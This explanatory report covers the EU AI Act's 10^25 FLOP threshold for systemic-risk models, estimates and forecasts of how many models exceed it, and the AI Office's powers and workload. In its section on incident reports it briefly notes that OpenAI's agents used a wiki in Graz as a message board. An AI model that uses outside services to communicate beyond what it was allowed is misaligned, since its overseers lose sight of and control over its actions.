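# The EU AI Office's capacity to supervise AI models above 10^25 FLOP

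## The 10^25 FLOP line and the office that supervises the models above it

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. That threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing, so the number of models above it rises each year. The European Commission's AI Office supervises all of them.

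The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants, and separately the general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on which many of those products run. A GPAI model can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, wherever it is based. Most GPAI providers have fairly light duties, chiefly documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk have much heavier duties, and the 10^25 FLOP line usually determines which providers these are.

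### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give providers two ways to estimate it.

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak they reached. In one worked example, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that training achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

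The other works from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text, counted again each time the model reads them). The 6 comes from the way training proceeds. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

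6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the line. The formula suits "dense" models like this one, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the formula overstates their total unless P counts only the active ones.

The Act counts cumulative compute, which includes more than the initial training run (pre-training). The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety testing does not count, and neither does compute used for failed experiments that taught the staff something but did not contribute to the model. When a smaller model is trained on the outputs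 of a "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the parent does not count either. A distilled model can therefore be quite capable and still fall below the line.

Providers estimate training compute themselves, using any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the line. The margin doesn't affect whether a model like Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold.

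### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Measuring these capabilities for every new model would be slow and open to dispute, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

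In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve. The compute threshold for presuming that a model has such capabilities stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it, which Article 51(3) empowers it to do. A model can therefore fall well behind the most advanced models and still exceed the threshold.

Article 51(1)(b) also lets the Commission place a model below the compute line in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

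Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP line, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute long before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total beforehand and to notify then if it exceeds 10^25. In principle, the Office therefore learns about a model before it exists. The notification must give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it. Later versions that the provider builds on the same pre-training run count as the same model, so the Office does not receive a new notification for every update.

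When notifying the European Commission, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not support the argument, because in the Commission's view a model with good mitigations still has the risks they address. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

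As worded, Article 52 makes it easier for a model to enter the class than to leave it. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. The article gives no matching right to a provider whose model entered through the compute presumption, even if the model is no longer at the frontier. That provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but the model is then new and probably near its best relative to rivals. The Commission may find another way to release ageing models, but Article 52 does not provide one.

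The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### What the provider owes

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model.

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
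- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from developing, releasing or using the model.
- It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must keep the model and the physical infrastructure behind it adequately secure against cyberattack.

The European Commission interprets the second of these duties as continuous, lasting from the start of pre-training for as long as the model is in use, so a provider with several such models on the market must keep fulfilling it for each one. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that turns the general wording of the duties into specific steps. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

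### The AI Office

The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and its references to the Office are legally references to the Commission. The Office has no legal personality of its own. Article 88, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, but for these models they can do little more than ask the Commission to act where they need it for their own work. Centralizing enforcement avoids the unevenness that has been a persistent problem in EU privacy law, where regulators in 27 countries share the job. It also means that no other regulator can take over the work when the Office is short of staff.

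Supervising the largest models is only one of its jobs. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

The Office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Several of its units promote AI in Europe, while the AI Safety unit assesses the most advanced models and their risks. The figure of more than 125 staff covers the whole Office; Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office now also enforces the rules for AI systems that come from the same provider as their underlying model,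 and for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

The Office has some outside help. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and in 2026 the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. A qualified alert from the panel needs the support of at least a simple majority of its members, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge complaints, and people who work with a provider can report violations through a confidential whistleblower channel. This help gives the Office information it would otherwise have to find itself, but its staff still have to read it and decide what to do.

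### What the Office can demand

The Act provides for requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures, with fines behind all of them.

Under Article 91 the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documents it is already required to keep, and any further information needed to judge whether it complies. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

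Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member-state representatives, or have the Commission appoint independent experts to do it. The Office may do this to check compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office can demand access to source code and the model's weights (its trained parameters), as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require logging to be switched off so that the provider cannot watch what the evaluators are doing.

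Article 93, which covers corrective measures, is oddly drafted. The Commission can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU, but that clause omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can also request measures to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the sole condition that the step is "necessary and appropriate". Only the second power, requesting mitigation of a specific risk, therefore requires the Office to test the model first, which takes staff and money.

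There are ways around this. A provider may offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the Office, and the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. It can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without first requesting any measures.

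Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether the provider broke a substantive duty, ignored a request for information, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting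 any time the case spends in court.

### From duties to enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

During the year in between, the Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it questions companies about their risk assessments and presses for improvements. The Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and says it will, if anything, intensify them, reserving its formal powers for cases where they fall short. The Office first used the mildest of those powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests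 for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

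## How many models are above the line, and how many are coming

Providers must notify the Commission of every model that crosses 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Office should have a fairly exact count, but it has not made one public. Article 52 sets no deadline for the public list of systemic-risk models, and the Commission does not appear to have published it. The Commission's web page for the article, which shows the law as of July 2026, links to the guidelines on general-purpose models but not to a list. In its FAQ for providers, the Commission calls notification one of the more straightforward duties and expects it "without any further delay", but does not say how many notifications it has received. Cornelißen reported that in September 2026 the Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

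Some caution is reasonable. Providers give notice before training starts, so a full list could reveal products that their competitors don't yet know about, but a total alone would reveal very little.

Every public number is therefore an outsider's estimate. The main source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. By October 2026, its database covered more than 3,600 models.

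### How outsiders estimate compute

To find models above the line, Epoch AI first looked for candidates among recent releases from the leading labs, the top scorers on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. For lesser-known developers, it looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the line. It searched Chinese leaderboards separately and checked every model that beat those just under 10^25 FLOP.

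When a developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training data, Epoch uses the formula from the previous section. Most of its more precise estimates come from this method. If those details are missing, Epoch can sometimes work from rough information about which chips the developer used and for how long, as it did for GPT-4. For Mistral Large, it divided the reported cost of training by what a cloud company charged for chips.

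Several of the most important developers publish none of this, so Epoch estimates the training compute of their language models from benchmark scores. Larger training runs generally produce higher scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that matches the score of the model it is estimating. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Developers get better results from the same compute each year, so curves fitted to older, less efficient models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

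Epoch tested the method by setting aside one model of known compute at a time and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25, so it still placed the model above the line. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 against a true figure of 0.79 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model in the systemic-risk class. Errors of this size are unlikely to change the classification of a model at 10^26, but they could change that of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch puts at 1.6 × 10^25 from benchmarks alone.

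The method doesn't work for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because they spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer, which raises their scores without extra training. Epoch instead judges o1 by the developer's hardware and the model that o1 probably builds on. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 produce better video and come from companies with plenty of chips, so Epoch counts both on the sensible guess that they took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

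### The count in mid-2025

Using these methods, Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers. It describes ten of the 33 estimates as speculative. It also found 22 models that it believes are below the line but can't confidently rule out. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55.

Epoch's list also overcounts. It includes Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure its developer announced, but the Act's presumption applies only above 10^25. It also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch added it.

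The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list gives a minimum for the number of models that developers had released by late 2026. It contains no version of GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Claude Fable 5. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced roughly two models above the line every month during 2024. At that pace the list would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025 and would reach about 69 by the end of 2026. These figures extrapolate from an old rate and can't replace a current count, but they can be compared with the forecasts.

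### Forecasts to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the threshold by the end of each year through 2028. It starts with the computing power available to the whole AI industry and works down to individual models.

First they project total AI compute. Data on past training suggests growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate analysis of chip production and data centers suggests 3.4 times. They give the second figure three times the weight of the first, a choice they describe as subjective, and get a median of about 4.1 times a year.

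Next they assume that 40% of this compute goes into training models that developers release, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes into research experiments, running models for users, and other work.

Finally, Kumar and Manning divide the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, a fairly steady pattern held in which most of the compute went into the largest models. In 2023 the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next factor of ten down used about 9%. Kumar and Manning assume later years will look similar. Their simulation draws models at random from each size band until it has used up that band's compute, then counts how many exceed 10^25 FLOP.

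The result depends heavily on how much of the total the largest training run consumes. At most two developers can train at that scale if it takes half, and at most twenty if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying this share, the growth rate and the split between sizes.

| End of year | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18 | 23 | 27 |
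| 2025 | 32 | 45 | 64 |
| 2026 | 51 | 77 | 119 |
| 2027 | 76 | 117 | 201 |
| 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |

The 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models, with a median of 165. The median rises by more models each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, although the percentage growth slows.

Kumar and Manning checked the simulation against 2020 to 2023, and all the observed counts fell within its 90% intervals. They consider this strong support for the forecast, but it's weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. The simulation also came close for 2024, giving 23 models when Epoch had found 24, partly because they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

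Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a second forecast published a month later, works in the opposite direction. It first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then projects how many notable models developers will publish each year and uses the historical distribution to estimate their sizes relative to the largest. A model is "notable" if it is state of the art, highly cited, very widely used, very expensive or historically important.

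The published figures are for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's, so they don't give a second estimate for the Act's threshold, but they do allow a comparison of the two methods. Epoch's median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and Kumar and Manning's is 24. Epoch's range runs from about 10 models if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. The similar medians are mildly reassuring, but both forecasts use the same Epoch database and would share any flaws in it.

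Epoch's back-test was more demanding. Epoch fitted a simplified version of its model to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024. Across four high thresholds, the predictions were off by about five models on average. When Epoch started from 2019 instead, they were off by about eight and a half.

Both forecasts probably undercount models in later years. The database covers notable models, which includes nearly every model close to the frontier but misses many far below it. Epoch AI found at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, of which only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. It warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the largest training run. If training runs keep growing as forecast, 10^25 will be about that far below the largest run by 2028.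 Kumar and Manning accept that their medians tend to be too low for this reason and advise using the whole interval.

### How the forecasts have held up

Epoch's count of 33 models by mid-2025 was already above the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. Extrapolating gives 69 models for the end of 2026, somewhat below their median of 77 and well within their interval of 51 to 119. The public data so far are consistent with the forecast but don't test it strongly.

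Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, which looks doubtful. When Epoch published, the largest run was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At that growth rate, the record would have reached around 5 × 10^27 by September 2026, but Epoch still listed the largest known run then as Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, barely more than Grok 3.

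Developers now disclose less about training, so there may be larger runs that nobody outside the companies has identified. There is also evidence that the companies have put their effort elsewhere: Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy spending on experiments to find more efficient training methods before committing to a very large run. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

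This affects forecasts for much higher thresholds more than the forecast for 10^25. A developer can keep training models at the scale of Grok 4 for years, and each will still use about fifty times the AI Act's threshold. The effect on the number of models above that threshold is hard to predict. If the largest runs take a smaller share of training compute, more is left for other large models, and Kumar and Manning's method would give a higher count. But compute used for experiments isn't available for training released models, which would lower the count. There is no strong reason to abandon their median, but it isn't reliable enough for anything precise.

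### What the law counts as one model

The forecasts count training runs or releases. The European Commission instead counts everything one provider builds on a large pre-training run as a single model, even versions with new names.

The European Commission says in its FAQ that developers constantly make changes of all sizes to their models, and that it's currently hard to say which changes should count as creating a new one. It chose the pre-training run as the boundary to provide legal certainty. It also concedes that outsiders may need non-public technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

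OpenAI's GPT-5 family shows how much this matters, with eight names released in under nine months. Epoch AI's data on model releases include GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5 Pro in October, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Its table of record-setting models adds GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro between February and April 2026.

If OpenAI built all eight releases on a single pre-training run, they are legally one model, and OpenAI owed the Commission one notification. If it carried out a new run for GPT-5.5, there are two models. At the other extreme, each numbered version from 5 to 5.5 could have its own run, which would make six models, since the Pro editions presumably share a run with the ordinary version of the same number. The release dates don't show which count is right, but OpenAI knows, and the AI Office can ask.

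Whether a release counts as a new model or a version of an older one can also change when the duties begin. GPT-5 came out five days after the cutoff for the longer transition period. If OpenAI had built it on the same training run as a model already on sale in the EU, it would legally be that older model, and OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's FAQ confirms that the transition period can still apply to a release "happening now". A provider could in principle keep improving an old base model for some time and stay within the transition period.

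The same reasoning applies to Epoch AI's own list, which has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch thinks o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the three entries count as one model under the guidelines. Epoch's later projections avoid this problem by counting training runs. They count V3 and R1 as one because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.

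Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that trained it further with more than that would have its own systemic-risk model and would have to notify the Commission. If Meta did the same training, the original and the modified version would count as one model.

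If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This can make the test stricter for a company that knows less. For a model of Llama's size, a company that doesn't know the original compute would reach the threshold with about a quarter of the compute needed by one that does.

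According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider "only in exceptional circumstances". In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its test, but it expects more to do so as companies spend more compute on them. Kumar and Manning thought their forecast might be too low because the Act could also cover companies that wrap a model in additional software. The Commission's test largely resolves this concern, because such software uses no training compute and so wouldn't meet it.

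### Other gaps between the public and legal counts

A model also has to be on the EU market. The European Commission interprets this broadly, so offering the model through an online interface, as a free download or inside a phone app is enough. But the Act doesn't cover a model offered only in China. Epoch's list includes models from ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI and the Saudi oil company Aramco, but doesn't show which are available in Europe.

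A developer that doesn't sell in Europe can still fall under the AI Act. If it supplies a model to a company outside Europe, and that company builds the model into a product for European customers, the model is on the EU market. The developer is then the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, in which case the company that built the product may become the provider instead.

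The guidelines also count a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Epoch can't count unannounced models, so its total could miss some that the law covers.

Providers and outsiders may also reach different compute totals for the same model. The Commission counts the compute a provider used to generate private training data, but multiplying parameters by training tokens leaves it out. A model that looks slightly too small from public information could therefore be above the line. Counting this compute might settle some of Epoch's 22 uncertain cases, but only the companies that trained those models could do it.

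Kumar and Manning, who wrote before the guidelines appeared, were also unsure whether video generators count. The Commission has since said that a text-to-video model is normally a general-purpose model if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 should therefore count, provided Epoch is right about their compute and they are on the EU market. A provider could still argue that its model does too narrow a range of tasks to be general-purpose.

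The legal count falls when a provider successfully challenges its model's classification. A new model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have used less than a fortieth of the compute of Grok 4, so its provider could have a good case. More new models should be in this position as the frontier advances. The European Commission also says it may consider evidence that a provider sends after notifying, and that its decision may set conditions for a later reassessment. This makes the procedure somewhat more flexible than Article 52 suggests. The Commission has published no figures on how many providers have challenged a classification or how many have succeeded.

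Withdrawals should also reduce the number of models that need continuing supervision. Kumar and Manning's totals are cumulative, so a model released in 2023 is still counted in the 2028 figure even if its developer shut it down years earlier. Models released for free download are harder to retire, because copies remain in circulation after the developer has moved on.

Most of these differences make the legal count smaller than the forecasts. The AI Office probably supervised fewer models in late 2026 than Kumar and Manning's 77, and perhaps far fewer if providers built most of their recent releases on a few pre-training runs. The number could still rise abruptly. Apart from Llama 4 Behemoth, the models on Epoch's list came out before August 2025, so those on the EU market had the longer transition, and any still in use on 2 August 2027 will have to comply in full from that day.

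### Models, providers and yearly releases

It is easy to confuse the number of models with the number of companies responsible for them. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, and 19 of them come from just three:

| Developers | Models on the list |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu AI | 2 each |
| ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco | 1 each |

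The Act could cover fewer than 12 providers, because some of these developers may not offer their models in the EU.

The median forecast of 165 models for 2028 includes all those released since 2023, and about 48 of them would be new that year. Neither figure is a forecast of product launches, because a single model in the legal sense can have several launches in a year, as may have happened with the GPT-5 family.

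There is no comparable forecast for the number of providers. Epoch AI lists it as a subject for future work. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train at the largest scales and point to xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals, but don't estimate how many more there will be. The number of models could double with few new providers if established companies train most of the new ones, but if the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP falls enough, many will come from companies that have never dealt with the AI Office.

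## The work that each model and each provider brings

A new model makes more work for the AI Office if it comes from a new company, because an established provider should already have a safety framework on file and a working relationship with the Office's staff.

### Before release

The first document the Office receives is the provider's notification. The filing is short, but staff have to check that the compute estimate is sound and that the model is new rather than a version of one they already know.

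A provider that argues its model poses no systemic risk makes much more work for the AI Office. Staff must compare the model's benchmark results with those of the best models available. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and a delay mostly hurts the provider, which must meet the duties for systemic-risk models in the meantime. Each case still takes expert time, however.

The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk across its models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires signatories to confirm the framework no later than four weeks after the notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must give the Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

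In the framework, the company explains what level of risk it will accept, divides risks into tiers and describes the safeguards that each tier needs. It also sets out who is responsible for managing the risks and when staff will run quick tests during a model's life. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. These estimates could help the Office plan its own work.

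The company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it. Each update comes with a list of changes, so later versions should be much quicker to read than the original. Smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting, which would save the Office time but leave it knowing less about companies that are likely to be new to it.

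The model report is probably the most demanding document to review. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, describes it as an account of the model's characteristics and of how the provider assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The provider must submit it before placing the model on the market, but if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the Code allows an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later.

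A provider doesn't need the Office's approval to release a model, so the model may already be in wide use when staff read the report. The provider also decides which risks are acceptable, and the Office has to judge whether the evidence supports that decision.

The provider must update the report if something, such as further training or giving the model new tools, materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For each of its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the provider will surpass it within a month, or it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model the provider has already fully assessed.

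A provider may have to send the Office a new report without having to send a new notification. If OpenAI built all eight GPT-5 releases on one pre-training run, it had to send one notification for the family but could have had to send up to seven updated reports. The number of notifications would then be a poor guide to how much the Office has to read.

### After release

For serious incidents, the Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into specific deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

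- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident that takes six months to resolve would produce about eight documents.

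Staff also have to check the documents' contents. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman wouldn't say when it had arrived. Cornelißen points out that the date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the agents' behaviour for weeks. The spokesman also said that these reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they plan. Staff therefore have to establish when OpenAI learned of the behaviour and whether its proposed measures are adequate.

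Some of the information relevant to an incident may be old. The law firm act legal's guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, stresses that providers need a system for recording information before an incident occurs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed risk management records for at least ten. This lets the Office investigate decisions made long before an incident, but it also means staff may have to read many records.

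Complaints from companies that build on a model and reports from whistleblowers can arrive at any time, and the AI Act sets the Office no deadline for answering either. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter argued that whistleblowers should have the same rights as people who report to national authorities, including response deadlines. Deadlines would protect whistleblowers but make it harder for a busy Office to put a report aside.

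A qualified alert from the Scientific Panel is more urgent because it has a two-week deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes that the panel can also request information, so the panel may have gathered some of the evidence before it sends an alert.

### What makes each task grow

Some of this work grows with the number of providers, some with the number of models on the market, and some with the number of new frontier models released each year. The table gives the main driver for each task, though several of these are judgement calls.

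| Task | Deadline | Grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Two weeks after the model crosses the line or the provider learns that it will | Models |
| Decision on a claim of no systemic risk | None for the Commission | Models |
| Safety framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before release; copy to the Office within five business days | Providers |
| Framework reassessment | Every 12 months, or sooner with cause | Providers |
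| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | New frontier releases |
| Model report update | Before release of a deliberate material change; at least every six months for a provider's most capable models | New frontier releases |
| Serious incident report | 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks, with a final report 60 days after resolution | Models |
| Downstream complaint | None for the Office | Models |
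| Whistleblower report | None for the Office | Providers |
| Qualified alert | Two weeks for the Office to decide whether to act | New frontier releases |

Trailing models also need model reports, but these should take less time to review. Samwald and his co-authors want the level of detail to be proportionate to the risk, and they don't require providers to repeat assessments that are still valid.

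Incident reports are the hardest work to assign to either the model or the provider. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, so the number of reports may depend more on what the best models can do and how widely people use them than on how many models exist.

### Estimating the yearly workload

A simple formula puts these tasks together:

W = pP + mM + fF

W is the staff hours needed per year, P the number of providers, M the number of models on the market and F the number of new frontier releases per year. The lowercase letters are the hours that each provider, model and release takes.

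The values p = 600, m = 150, f = 1,500 and F = 12 are illustrative, not measurements. The first three amount to about 15 working weeks a year for each provider, four for each model, and most of one person's working year for each new frontier release.

| | Smaller case | Larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Providers (P) | 15 | 40 |
| Models (M) | 33 | 165 |
| New frontier releases (F) | 12 | 12 |
| Hours on providers | 9,000 | 24,000 |
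| Hours on models | 4,950 | 24,750 |
| Hours on new frontier releases | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Total hours (W) | 31,950 | 66,750 |

The two values for M are Epoch AI's count for mid-2025 and Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028. The figure of 40 providers is a guess. The figure of 15 is the top of the range given by the Code's drafters, who say in their statement that they wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

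The number of models rises fivefold, but the work only about doubles, mainly because F stays at 12 and an extra model takes only a tenth as long as a new frontier release. New providers account for 15,000 of the 34,800 additional hours.

Other assumptions give quite different results:

- If the number of providers stays at 15, the total reaches only 51,750 hours, about 1.6 times the smaller case.
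- If each model takes 600 hours instead of 150, the work triples, from 46,800 hours to 141,000.
- If frontier releases also rise fivefold, to 60 a year, the total is 138,750 hours, more than four times the smaller case.

Keeping m low is reasonable because older models change less and the Code lets their providers report less. The figure of 165 also includes withdrawn models, which should need little attention.

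Holding F at 12 is harder to defend. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, Google alone would release about 30 models a year. If each took 1,500 hours, they would need 45,000 hours, more than the smaller case's total.

The actual workload is probably much lower, because some of these models may share a pre-training run and staff can read an updated report faster than a new one. But the Office can't dismiss them all as minor products, because Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third among all models. The workload therefore depends heavily on how different a release has to be before the Office gives it a full review.

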